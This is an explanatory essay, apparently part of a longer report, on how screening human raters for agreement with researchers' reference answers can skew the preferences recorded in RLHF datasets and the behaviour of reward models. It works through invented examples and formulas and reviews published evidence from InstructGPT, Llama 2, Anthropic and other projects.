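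Developers also differ in how strictly they apply a threshold. The InstructGPT team used soft cutoffs, choosing raters from anonymised results who did well across all four criteria, and described the final choice as subjective. This let the team keep someone who ranked outputs differently from the researchers but knew a lot about a particular community. It also makes the selection hard for an outsider to reconstruct. A fixed rule such as Meta's 27 matches out of 31 is easier to check, but it rejects a candidate with 26 matches whatever the reason for the other five.

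None of these reports explains why the team chose its threshold. A developer could reasonably set one by giving the test to researchers who did not help write the reference answers. If they average 73%, a threshold of 85% requires candidates to agree with the reference answers more often than the team's own members do. The developer could then lower the threshold or remove the items that the researchers fail. The share of careful candidates who pass will still depend on how many contested items remain and on luck, particularly in a test of only ten items.

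Developers can apply an agreement threshold to individual answers as well as to raters. Raters on the 2020 summarising project used a nine-point scale to rate their confidence that one summary was better than another. For each rater, the researchers found the confidence level above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80% of the time. They used only answers above that level to choose between reward models.

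This keeps every rater in the pool, which is an advantage over dismissing some of them. But it also means the researchers judged their reward models on the comparisons where they and the raters were most likely to agree. A reward model that handled contested comparisons badly might score only slightly lower as a result.

### Testing once or throughout the project

The tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2 took place before raters joined. An entry test is cheap and easy to explain, but it cannot detect someone who passes and later starts to rush. In the 2019 project, Scale tested raters continuously by mixing items that had reference answers into their ordinary work. How often a rater saw these items depended partly on Scale's confidence in that rater.

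The test items came from the original language model, so raters could begin to tell them apart from real work as training changed the model's outputs. The project also retrained its reward model while raters were still working, so some of a poor rater's answers might already have gone into the reward model by the time Scale identified that person.

Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the second problem by collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining between them. They drew between 10% and 20% of each rater's items from a shared pool to measure how often raters agreed with one another. The researchers also occasionally did the task themselves and measured how often each rater agreed with them. They discussed difficult comparisons with raters in a chat room, during office hours and sometimes in individual video calls.

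The researchers also watched for gradual changes in the raters' standards. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people. A large change in how often raters chose the human summaries would have shown that the raters' preferences were shifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check needs no reference answers, so it can show a change without treating either the old or the new preference as wrong.

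Continuous testing against the researchers' answers, much more than an entry test, gives raters a reason to guess what the researchers would choose on every item, because the raters know their jobs depend on matching. A rater who prefers a joke to a refusal may still pick the refusal because it seems safer. Such guessing may be acceptable when raters are applying a developer's policy, but it would spoil data meant to record the raters' own preferences.

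Dismissing the lowest performers also differs from applying a fixed threshold. A team that repeatedly replaces its lowest-scoring rater will keep removing people even after all the remaining raters are careful, when the differences in their scores may mostly reflect luck or taste.

### Selecting for agreement and training for agreement

An agreement rate can rise because a developer uses different raters or because the same raters have learned to answer differently. Suppose five of ten raters match the researchers 60% of the time and the other five match them 80% of the time, for an average of 70%. The developer can raise the average to 80% by dismissing the first five, even if no rater answers any differently, or by keeping all ten and teaching the first five to match the researchers 80% of the time.

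Rater agreement on BeaverTails, a safety dataset that researchers at Peking University released in 2023, rose from 60–70% to 88–92% in two months. The figures alone do not show how much of the increase came from practice, clearer guidelines or changes in the team. To find out, a developer would need to record each rater's score before any feedback, follow the same raters over time, and test them on new items that nobody had explained to them.

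The effect of detailed guidelines in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that training can work without selection. When the goal is to apply a written rule, training raters first lets a developer keep someone who knows a dialect or a medical specialty but had misunderstood the rule. It also gives raters a fair chance to learn the rule before the developer decides whom to keep.

When an item is contested, selection removes the people who would have chosen the joke, but those who remain may be giving their honest opinion. Training keeps those who would have chosen the joke and teaches them to choose the refusal. A survey of the raters' ages, nationalities or even political views would then show a varied team, even though their recorded preferences followed the researchers' view. Giving more weight to an underrepresented group's ratings would not restore its preferences, because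 its members would no longer be reporting them.

In the 2020 summarising project, raters received feedback on the researchers' choices during training, and the researchers then kept those who agreed with them often enough. This favoured people who already shared the researchers' taste and people who learned it quickly, and the agreement rate could not be used to tell these two groups apart. That may not have mattered much for the project, since the researchers had said that the goal was their own idea of a good summary, but it would matter to anyone who later used the comparisons as evidence of what readers prefer.

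### Choosing raters by their writing

Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter raters by agreement or by any other direct measure of the quality of their choices, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The raters held conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each step. The researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that varied data from many people would be worth as much as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

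The researchers did still select workers. They invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data from that marketplace. The researchers looked at this group's conversations and kept working with those who wrote in a sophisticated and varied way. They vetted workers from the freelancing website Upwork in a similarly light way, and banned a few people whose work was very poor.

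Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and held more interesting conversations would probably be better judges of the responses. They screened raters on their writing partly because it was easier to check than judgement. When they later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 items, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor compared with that in OpenAI's projects.

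If the two options were equally likely, 63% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.26, and the 77% in the 2020 summarising project to about 0.54. Screening alone may not explain the difference. OpenAI's raters compared short summaries under detailed instructions, while Anthropic's judged open-ended conversations with few instructions. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their 320 items were an unrepresentative sample. They had invited raters to use their own intuitions, so some disagreement with the researchers was to be expected.

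Selecting raters on their writing avoids rejecting someone because they preferred the joke, but it probably favours people who have more formal education, are fluent in the kind of English the researchers use, and enjoy long discussions. A nurse who types short, practical questions between shifts may be an excellent judge of whether an answer is useful, but her conversations would look unsophisticated. The researchers would also be less likely to notice her, because they mainly assessed the workers who produced the most data.

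Someone can also judge text well in a language they write badly. This matters for InstructGPT and Llama 2 too, since both combined agreement tests with writing tests. A writing test makes sense for raters who will produce example answers, but a reading test is closer to the job if they will only compare outputs.

Raters who write well don't necessarily check facts carefully either. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with broken web links. A short test on spotting broken links and false dates would have addressed this without requiring raters to share the researchers' tastes.

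### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some developers still use agreement tests, though recent public examples are scarce. One comes from PLLuM, a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions with government funding. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference-training dataset of about 100,000 items. The project reportedly tested candidate raters on 100 samples with reference labels.

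A developer can learn more about a candidate from a test of that length than from one with ten or even 31 items. The developer could report separate scores for grammar, facts, safety rules and contested questions, so that a candidate's politics did not hide their skill at spotting errors. The builders of PLLuM wanted a model that reflected Polish language and culture, and a Polish research team can probably write better reference answers about grammar or history than a foreign one. But the team's answer to a question that divides Polish voters would be no more representative than OpenAI's answer to a question that divides Americans.

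Developers who replace some raters with AI models face the same decisions. They can test whether an AI judge is good enough by comparing its choices with human labels. If the researchers wrote those labels, this is an agreement test in which the candidate is a model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports an early comparison of this kind. On the same 320 or so items, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned from raters' choices. This is probably because it had averaged out some of the individual raters' mistakes, much as a vote among three people does.

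*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether an AI model can justifiably replace human raters. It applies the procedure to six models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI. GPT-4o's results ranged from very good on some datasets to very poor on others, so a developer cannot assume that a judge suitable for one task will be suitable for the next.

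Testing an AI judge differs from testing a person because the developer can repeatedly rewrite the judge's instructions and test it again. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions on the same 100 labels, and each version would match the researchers 70% of the time in the long run. If the results varied independently, the best version would score about 80% by luck. The developer should choose the instructions using one set of labels and report the agreement rate on another.

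The labels also need to suit the judge's purpose. To test a judge meant to predict what users like, the developer needs labels from users, and more than one per item. The public splits 70/30 in favor of the joke, so a judge that always picks it matches the majority every time but records a 100/0 split. Counting matches with the majority would give this judge a perfect score, while comparing its predicted vote shares with the real ones would reveal the error.

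## Calculating what a test does to the pool and the recorded preferences

An agreement test can change what a dataset records even if every rater answers honestly. The size of the change depends on how much pass rates differ between groups of candidates and how differently those groups would vote. A small model shows how the two combine. All its figures except the pass mark are invented for illustration.

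### One test and two groups

Suppose 70% of candidates are in group A and match the reference answers 90% of the time, while the other 30% are in group B and match them 80% of the time. The test has 31 items, and candidates need at least 27 matches to pass, as in the third test in *Llama 2*.

Members of B may be just as careful as members of A. If 25 of the items are factual and 6 are contested, a member of B who matches 90% of the factual answers and 40% of the contested ones will match about 80% of all 31. A member of A who shares most of the researchers' tastes will match 90% of both.

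To keep the calculation simple, assume that a candidate has the same chance, p, of matching each reference answer, and that the items are independent. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(31, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(31 − k), summed over k = 27 to 31

Here C(31, k) is the number of ways to pick which k items match. A candidate can have up to four mismatches and still pass. Members of A average 3.1 mismatches and pass about 81% of the time, while members of B average 6.2 and pass about 23% of the time. The 87% threshold lies between the two groups' average agreement rates, so a 10-point difference in agreement produces a 58-point difference in pass rates.

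Of 1,000 candidates, about 565 of the 700 in group A and about 69 of the 300 in group B would pass. Group B would fall from 30% of the candidates to about 11% of the pool.

### From the pool to the reward model

Now suppose the raters who passed compare the joke about the politician with the refusal. In earlier examples the public preferred the joke, but most of these candidates prefer the refusal (80% of A and 30% of B). If every candidate had been admitted, 65% of votes would favour the refusal (0.7 × 0.8 plus 0.3 × 0.3). In the screened pool, about 75% do.

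Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the test raises the reward gap in favour of the refusal from about 0.62 to 1.08. This may make little difference to the finished model. With even starting odds and a drift penalty of 0.2, as in the earlier example, a model trained to the exact optimum would favour the refusal by about 22 to 1 without the test and by more than 200 to 1 with it. Users would nearly always get the refusal either way.

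The test matters more when opinion is closely divided. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 70% of A and 20% of B prefer the refusal. Among all the candidates, 45% prefer the refusal, so most prefer the joke. The same test leaves a pool that is about 78% A and 22% B, in which about 59% prefer the refusal. The reward gap rises from −0.20 to 0.36. At the exact optimum, a model that would have favoured the joke by nearly 3 to 1 without the test favours the refusal by about 6 to 1.

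If two equal groups differ by 50 percentage points in their support for the refusal, this test would turn any majority for the joke smaller than about 64% into a majority for the refusal.

### The general formula

The same reasoning works for any number of groups, or for candidates who don't fall into groups at all. Let s be a candidate's chance of passing, and let y be 1 if the candidate prefers the refusal and 0 otherwise. The average of y over all candidates, E[y], is the share who prefer the refusal. Among those who pass, each candidate counts in proportion to s, so the expected share is very nearly E[sy] / E[s]. Subtracting one from the other gives:

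shift = E[sy] / E[s] − E[y] = Cov(s, y) / E[s]

The covariance, Cov(s, y), measures how much the chance of passing and the preference rise and fall together. With two groups, it is the product of each group's share of the candidates, the difference in pass rates and the difference in preferences. In the first example, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.578 × 0.5, or about 0.061. Dividing by the average pass rate of 0.633 gives a shift of 9.6 percentage points, from 65% to about 75%.

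If the errors that make people fail are unrelated to their preferences, the covariance is zero and the test does not shift the result. Suppose some candidates fail because the test displays badly on phones, and phone users like the joke as much as everyone else. Rejecting them makes the pool smaller and the estimate less precise, but the remaining candidates like the joke at the same rate as the full group of applicants.

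The number of people a test rejects is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Survey researchers reached a similar conclusion about people who don't answer surveys. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reports that a compilation of 59 studies found very little correlation between the share of people who did not respond and the resulting bias. In one comparison, a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a longer one with a 50% response rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 measures.

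The shift also varies from item to item within one dataset. In the first example, B's share of the pool falls by about 19 points, so the shift is about 0.19 times the difference between the groups' preferences. If A and B differed by 10 points in their support for an output, the test would move the recorded share by about 2 points. The recorded share would hardly change on the Berlin Wall item, where nearly everyone in both groups prefers the correct date. A developer could therefore check a hundred ordinary comparisons, find no distortion, and still have a badly skewed record of the few items that divide people.

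### Very strict tests

The formula divides by the average pass rate, so a small difference between the groups' pass rates can change the pool a lot when few applicants pass. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) chose 29 raters from 1,000 applicants, using the ten-item test described earlier and a check of the reasons applicants wrote for their choices. Suppose a process this selective admitted 3.5% of group A and 1.5% of group B. The difference is only 2 percentage points, but members of A would be more than twice as likely to get in. Group B would fall from 30% of the applicants to about 16% of the pool, and support for the refusal would rise from 65% to about 72%. Developers should compare pass rates as ratios, because a small difference in percentage points can look harmless.

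The scoring rule also affects who passes. Li and colleagues let applicants answer that neither output was significantly better, and counted this as half a match. An applicant who matched eight of ten answers and chose "neither" on the other two would have scored 90% and cleared the 85% threshold, while one who matched eight and disagreed on two would have scored 80% and failed. A rule like this favours people with weak opinions over people with strong dissenting ones, even if they agree with the researchers equally often.

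### Changing the length and the threshold

The table applies several tests to the candidates in the first example, of whom 30% belong to B and 65% prefer the refusal. The last column gives the chance of passing by tossing a coin on every item, if each item has two possible answers.

| Test | A who pass | B who pass | B's share of the pool | Votes for the refusal | Reward gap | Coin-tossers who pass |
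|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 30% | 65% | 0.62 | 100% |
| 24 of 31 | 99% | 73% | 24% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.2% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 38% | 18% | 71% | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 27 of 31 | 81% | 23% | 11% | 75% | 1.08 | Less than 0.01% |
| 87 of 100 | 88% | 5% | 2% | 79% | 1.32 | Practically none |

The ten-item test has the highest percentage threshold, but it removes fewer members of B than the 27-of-31 test. Luck affects scores more on a short test, so more members of B pass and more members of A fail by chance. A 100-item test with nearly the same percentage threshold as the 31-item test separates the groups almost completely.

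Test designers normally want this kind of precision, but adding items makes a test more reliable without making it measure the right thing. If the items measure skill, a longer test admits more skilled people and fewer lucky ones. If some of the items measure taste, a longer test is also better at removing people whose tastes differ from the researchers'.

Lowering the threshold from 27 matches out of 31 to 24 would still reject all but about one in 600 coin-tossers, and it would admit almost three quarters of B. A threshold of 24 is slightly stricter than the roughly 75% that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The three extra matches that the 27-of-31 rule requires mostly exclude people who were reading the items.

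There is still a strong case for having some test, because careless raters also distort the data. Suppose 20% of the candidates toss a coin on everything, while the other 80% are the careful members of A and B from the first example. With no test, 62% of votes favour the refusal, although 65% of the careful candidates prefer it. The 24-of-31 test raises the share of votes to 68%, which is 3 points too high instead of 3 points too low. The 27-of-31 test gives an error of nearly 10 points. The 24-of-31 test would make the data more accurate for a developer with many more coin-tossers, but less accurate for one with hardly any.

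### Using only factual items

Suppose the developer replaces the six contested items with factual ones, and careful members of both groups match 90% of the reference answers. Both groups now pass 81% of the time. Group B stays at 30% of the pool, the recorded share stays at 65%, and coin-tossers still fail. The test rejects 19% of careful candidates through bad luck, which wastes recruiting money but favours neither side of the argument about the joke.

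However, this holds only if the two groups do equally well on the facts. If the items are about American history and B consists mainly of people educated elsewhere, B might match only 80% of the answers, and the results would be the same as in the first example. The researchers would have asked nothing about politics or humour, but they would still have removed most of the people who liked the joke. Even simple attention checks can have this problem. Rettig and Blom (2024) find that attention in surveys varies with age, gender and education, and conclude that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample.

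*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) gives a real example. Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 people in the United States just after the 2024 presidential election, using an online sample that anyone could sign up for. The survey included trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the person used an invented social media platform or had visited the International Space Station. About 18% of people said yes to at least one. The share flagged was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among non-Hispanic white people, and 9 points higher among men than among women.

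Before Pew removed anyone, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each. After Pew removed the flagged people and reweighted the rest, Harris led by 3 points. This was further from the real result, in which Trump won by about 2 points. But other measures improved. The share of people who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions fell from 7% to 1%, and the average effect of answer order fell from 7 points to 3.

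Mercer explains that Harris supporters seem to have been overrepresented among the genuine respondents. Insincere respondents had masked this by disproportionately claiming to have voted for Trump, perhaps because he had won. Many had probably also lied about being Hispanic. The trap questions therefore seem to have removed mostly insincere respondents and exposed an existing selection effect. A change in the results after screening shows only that the people who failed had answered differently from those who passed, not that the test was unfair.

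A test with no reference answers can shift the results too. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the more consistent raters also tended to see more harm. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to the maximum can't be very inconsistent. Either way, a developer who kept only the consistent raters would collect stricter judgements of harm.

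### Testing after filling quotas

Some developers set quotas for how many raters to recruit from each group, so that every group has enough. If the developer then gives everyone an agreement test, the final pool depends on each group's pass rate as well as the quotas. In the example with two equal groups, half of the recruits are from B, but only 22% of the final pool is. The developer could truthfully report recruiting equal numbers from each group, but this would not describe the people who produced the data.

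To finish with 50 raters from each group, the developer would have to test about 62 members of A and 219 members of B. This would balance the groups, but the developer would accept a much smaller share of the people tested from B than from A.

Quality checks at the end of a project can undo quotas in the same way. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of safety ratings from raters in the United States. The researchers planned to recruit 120 people, with equal numbers in each of 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They recruited 123 and later removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

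The removals cannot be the only reason for this imbalance, because at least 49 of the original 123 raters (40%) must have belonged to Generation Z, compared with the planned third. Finding out how much the removals added would require comparing the age groups before and after. Publishing the excluded ratings also helps. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They left raters who failed their quality checks out of the main results but kept them in the dataset, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with them included.

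### Selection within groups

So far, every member of B has had the same chance of passing, but members of real groups differ. In the dataset that Rastogi and colleagues collected, the largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and white raters, yet the probability that a Black rater would give an image a higher harm score than a white rater was only 0.57. Knowing two raters' ethnic groups therefore helps little in predicting which of them will object more to an image. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that some polarization among raters cannot be attributed to any possible grouping of them.

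Suppose half of B matches 90% of the reference answers, and 50% of this half prefer the refusal. The other half matches 70%, and 10% of them prefer the refusal. On average, B still matches 80% of the answers and 30% of its members prefer the refusal, as in the first example.

About 81% of the first half of B pass the 27-of-31 test, but only about 2% of the second half do. Nearly all the members of B in the pool therefore come from the first half, which is more like the researchers. About 49% of these members prefer the refusal, compared with 30% of B as a whole.

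This affects what a developer can correct later. In the first example, giving B's votes more weight, so that B again makes up 30% of the total, would restore the correct figure of 65%. Here the screened pool records about 74%, and the same reweighting lowers it only to about 71%. The remaining 6-point error comes from the people missing from B.

Weighting corrects for uneven response in only some surveys. In one education survey that the National Research Council discusses, women responded more often than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem. In surveys of volunteering, the usual weighting cannot remove the bias, because people who volunteer are more likely to respond even within demographic groups. An agreement test that includes contested items seems more like the volunteering case, because a person's chance of passing depends directly on their opinions.

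### Which assumptions matter most

The results depend on the assumption that items are independent. In the earlier example of a test with 25 factual and 6 contested items, members of B match 90% of the factual answers and 40% of the contested ones. If each item is independent, about 20% of B pass, close to the 23% in the simple model. If a single underlying taste instead determines all six contested answers, so that 40% of B agree with the researchers on all of them and 60% on none, about 36% of B pass. The pool would then contain more members of B than if the items were independent, and a table of the raters' backgrounds would look better, but every member of B in the pool would have agreed with the researchers on all six contested items.

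In the model, each rater also makes the same number of comparisons. In practice, a few people may do most of the work, as about 20 workers did in one part of Anthropic's 2022 project. If each member of A in the screened pool made twice as many comparisons as each member of B, B would supply about 6% of the votes instead of 11%, and support for the refusal would reach 77%. The formula still works if s stands for the expected number of comparisons per candidate, counting zero for those who fail.

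The formula measures the shift from the candidates to the pool, so it leaves out any difference that already existed between the candidates and the target population. It also assumes that raters who pass the test then vote honestly, instead of guessing what the researchers would choose.

The relative pass rates of people who hold different preferences matter most, and a developer can measure their effect without dividing anyone into groups. The shift also equals the share of candidates who fail, multiplied by the difference in preferences between those who pass and those who fail. In the first example, 37% fail. About 75% of those who pass prefer the refusal, compared with about 48% of those who fail. That difference is about 27 points, and 37% of it is again roughly 10 points.

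To calculate this, a project needs to:

- ask every candidate a few contested questions that do not count towards the score, and tell them so
- keep the answers of the people who fail
- record each candidate's answer to every test item, because the average agreement rate hides differences within groups
- count how many comparisons each admitted rater goes on to make.

With 200 candidates and figures like those in the first example, the estimated shift on a single question would usually be within about 5 points of the true shift, which is precise enough to detect a shift of 10 points but not one of 2 or 3. Adding the questions would take little extra effort, since the candidates are already taking a test, but a developer cannot do the calculation if it has discarded the failed candidates' answers.

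## Checking whether screening changed real datasets and models

Published accounts of agreement tests leave out the answers of candidates who failed, so outsiders cannot directly calculate how much the tests changed the data. They can still check the steps that would produce a change. An agreement test changes a model's behaviour only if some groups match the reference answers less often than others, losing those people changes the recorded votes, and training on the changed votes alters the model. Researchers have measured parts of each step, but seldom in a project that used an agreement test.

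### How much groups differ in matching a reference

Many dataset creators collect several labels for each item but keep only the majority label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) examines whose views this practice favours. In one dataset, 1,481 raters judged whether texts were positive or negative. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each rater's labels agreed with the majority's, and found very low agreement for more than 450 raters.

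White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38. The gap between moderates and liberals was nearly as large as the gap between white and Black raters, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that politics makes no difference.

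All these gaps are small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was 0.26 for white raters and 0.27 for Black raters. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cutoff of 0.6 would admit about 24% of the white raters and 20% of the Black raters. At those rates, a group that made up 30% of the candidates would make up about 26% of the pool. In the invented example with a 27-of-31 test, that share fell to 11%. The evidence for this small gap may also be weaker than it looks, because the significance test seems to have used about 2,390 scores from 1,481 raters and may have counted some people more than once.

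The reference here was also easier to match than a research team's answers. Each text had only about four labels, so a rater's own vote was roughly a quarter of the votes that determined the majority they were compared with. Raters might differ more in how well they match a small team of researchers who share a background and an employer.

Raters' politics seems to matter more when the material is political. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters labelled social media posts about US elections. Their ideology helped predict whether they would call a post speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). This was the strongest demographic influence on any of the five labels, but ideology still accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the speculation label (0.27 squared).

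In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues found much less difference between groups. They asked 550 raters to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team. Ten raters judged each of about 2,260 dilemmas. The researchers compared how often each group chose the action that expressed a particular trait. American and English raters both chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time, and men and women differed by only 2 percentage points. Among sizeable groups, the largest gap was 6 points, between raters under 35 and those aged 45 to 54.

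These averages could hide a lot of disagreement. Two groups could each choose the empathetic action in 42 of 100 dilemmas and still disagree about 84 of them, if they never chose it in the same dilemma. An agreement test scores people item by item, so it would distinguish these groups. The study also has no breakdown by race or politics, and about 93% of the ratings came from American and English raters.

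### Political opponents can prefer the same answer

People who disagree about an issue may still agree on how an assistant should discuss it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,434 people in the United States about 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants gave their own position on an issue and then rated an AI answer without knowing which model had written it. Some answers argued for one side, and others gave each side a short paragraph.

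The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of a balanced answer was, on average, less than 10% lower than their approval of one that argued for their own side. So an item on a politically charged topic isn't always contested. If a test item pairs a balanced answer about abortion with a rambling one, supporters and opponents of legal abortion will probably choose the same answer, and the item will test whether they read carefully.

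The result might not hold if the other output took a side. Participants rated one answer at a time, and a small difference in approval could become a large difference in votes when people have to choose between answers. Someone who rates a balanced answer 7 out of 10 and a supportive one 8 may pick the supportive one every time. Because the outputs matter as well as the prompt, searching the prompts for political words is an unreliable way to find contested items.

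### OpenAI's unscreened raters

The InstructGPT study comes closest to a direct check of screening. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters through the same contracting companies without giving them the screening test. These held-out raters judged the finished model but produced none of its training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters.

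This is reassuring because other contractors would probably have liked the model less if the test had picked people with unusual tastes and training had fitted the model to those tastes. The screened raters also agreed with one another less often, so the agreement rates give no sign that screening produced an unusually like-minded group.

However, agreement within each group does not show that the groups agree with each other. If 85% of one group prefers the joke about the politician and 85% of the other prefers the refusal, two people from the same group will agree about 75% of the time, even though the groups have opposite preferences. Agreement also depends on how similar the outputs are, so the unscreened raters might have agreed more often only because they had easier comparisons.

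Raters' preference for InstructGPT is weak evidence about contested items because its outputs were so much better than GPT-3's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A rater who disliked how InstructGPT handled politics would still have had good reason to prefer it on most prompts.

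Few prompts would have revealed a difference in values between screened and unscreened raters. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 6.9% contained sensitive content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. If the test prompts were similar, and unscreened raters chose InstructGPT's output 50 percentage points less often than screened raters on sensitive prompts, its overall preference rate would have fallen by only about 3.5 points. If the groups differed that much only on moral judgements, the drop would have been about half a point. The margin of error on the 85% figure was 3 points, so the researchers could easily have missed a serious disagreement. Requests for opinions were more common, at 11.2% of the test prompts, but many of them may have been uncontroversial, such as requests for film recommendations.

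Hiring through the same companies keeps recruitment roughly constant, which helps isolate the effect of the test. But if few people with a particular preference worked for those companies, it could be missing from both groups, and the comparison would not reveal it. Both groups presumably also followed OpenAI's instructions, which would have made their choices more alike. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that more work is needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

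Another InstructGPT experiment tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters they were not trained on. The researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for the raters whose choices the models had learned from and 69.6% for the group left out. All five groups seem to have consisted of screened raters, since the unscreened ones supplied no training data. The 2.8-point drop therefore shows how well a reward model generalises from some raters who passed the test to others who passed it, and does not measure the effect of screening. Testing the same models on the unscreened raters' choices, especially on sensitive prompts, would have shown whether accuracy fell further.

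### Dropping the raters who agreed least

In OpenAI's 2020 summarising project, Stiennon and colleagues tried training reward models without data from raters with poorer agreement rates. They report that this "did not help" accuracy. They also tried removing choices that raters had made with low confidence. Those choices were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model still did better when they were included.

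Imperfect raters can be worth keeping. Suppose that raters make their mistakes independently and that most of a pool's raters are each right 73% of the time. Adding raters who are right more than about 63% of the time then makes the pool's majority vote more reliable. In the 2020 project, even the least proficient raters matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. Dropping them would have removed useful votes along with some errors.

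The finding suggests that selecting raters more strictly for agreement may bring little benefit once a developer has screened and trained them. It is more striking because the researchers chose between reward models using only answers they expected to match their own 80% of the time. If they also used those answers to judge this experiment, the comparison should have favoured the raters who agreed with them most.

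The experiment does not show that the original agreement test was useless. Every rater had already passed that test, and the researchers had dismissed the lowest performers, so the experiment probably included few people who clicked at random, whereas an unscreened pool might contain many. The researchers also give no figures for the change in accuracy, so the effect could have been zero or slightly harmful.

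The finding also doesn't establish whose preferences the data recorded. A reward model can predict raters' choices about summaries equally well with or without a small group of dissenters in the data, because they made few of the choices. But removing them might greatly change its accuracy on the comparisons where they disagreed with everyone else.

### The argument that screening affected models' politics

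The best-known claim that screening affects finished models comes from Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They write that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF and that the exact cause "remains unclear". They note that OpenAI chose raters for agreement with its researchers, which they say "suggests a clear selection effect", and that the raters differed from the general population in nationality and age.

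The claim about selection is hard to dispute. It is much less certain that OpenAI's test changed the rater pool's politics, because nobody has published how liberals and conservatives scored on it. Casper and colleagues suggest that selection may have caused the political shift, but they do not claim to have shown it.

Their main evidence for the shift itself comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. These researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of each group of Americans who chose it, using this score:

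similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the group's answers. If a model always picks the first of four options and a group always picks the last, W is 3 and the similarity is 0. Identical distributions score 1. The table shows average scores for six of the models.

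| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI davinci (base model) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.008 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| AI21 j1-grande (base model) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
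| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.008 |

The answers of OpenAI's base model, davinci, were about equally close to those of liberals and conservatives, while its later tuned models were closer to liberals. The differences are small. One tuned model, text-davinci-003, was further than davinci from every group, including liberals, partly because it typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one answer, whereas real groups are divided. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common views among liberals and moderates. One would expect this if reinforcement learning had magnified a majority's lead.

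AI21's tuned model also moved slightly towards liberals, but like its base model it remained closest to moderates. Human feedback therefore does not seem to push every model equally far towards liberals. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the raters, because a company may also have changed the pretraining data and other parts of its method between models.

Santurkar and colleagues note that the opinions of OpenAI's tuned models resembled those of liberal, wealthy, well-educated Americans, and that these groups "line up with" the demographics of the InstructGPT raters. But OpenAI surveyed the raters about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, not politics or income, so the match rests mostly on education and youth. The researchers also warn that they cannot identify the raters behind these models from the models' opinions, because OpenAI has not made the datasets or raters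 for its commercial systems public.

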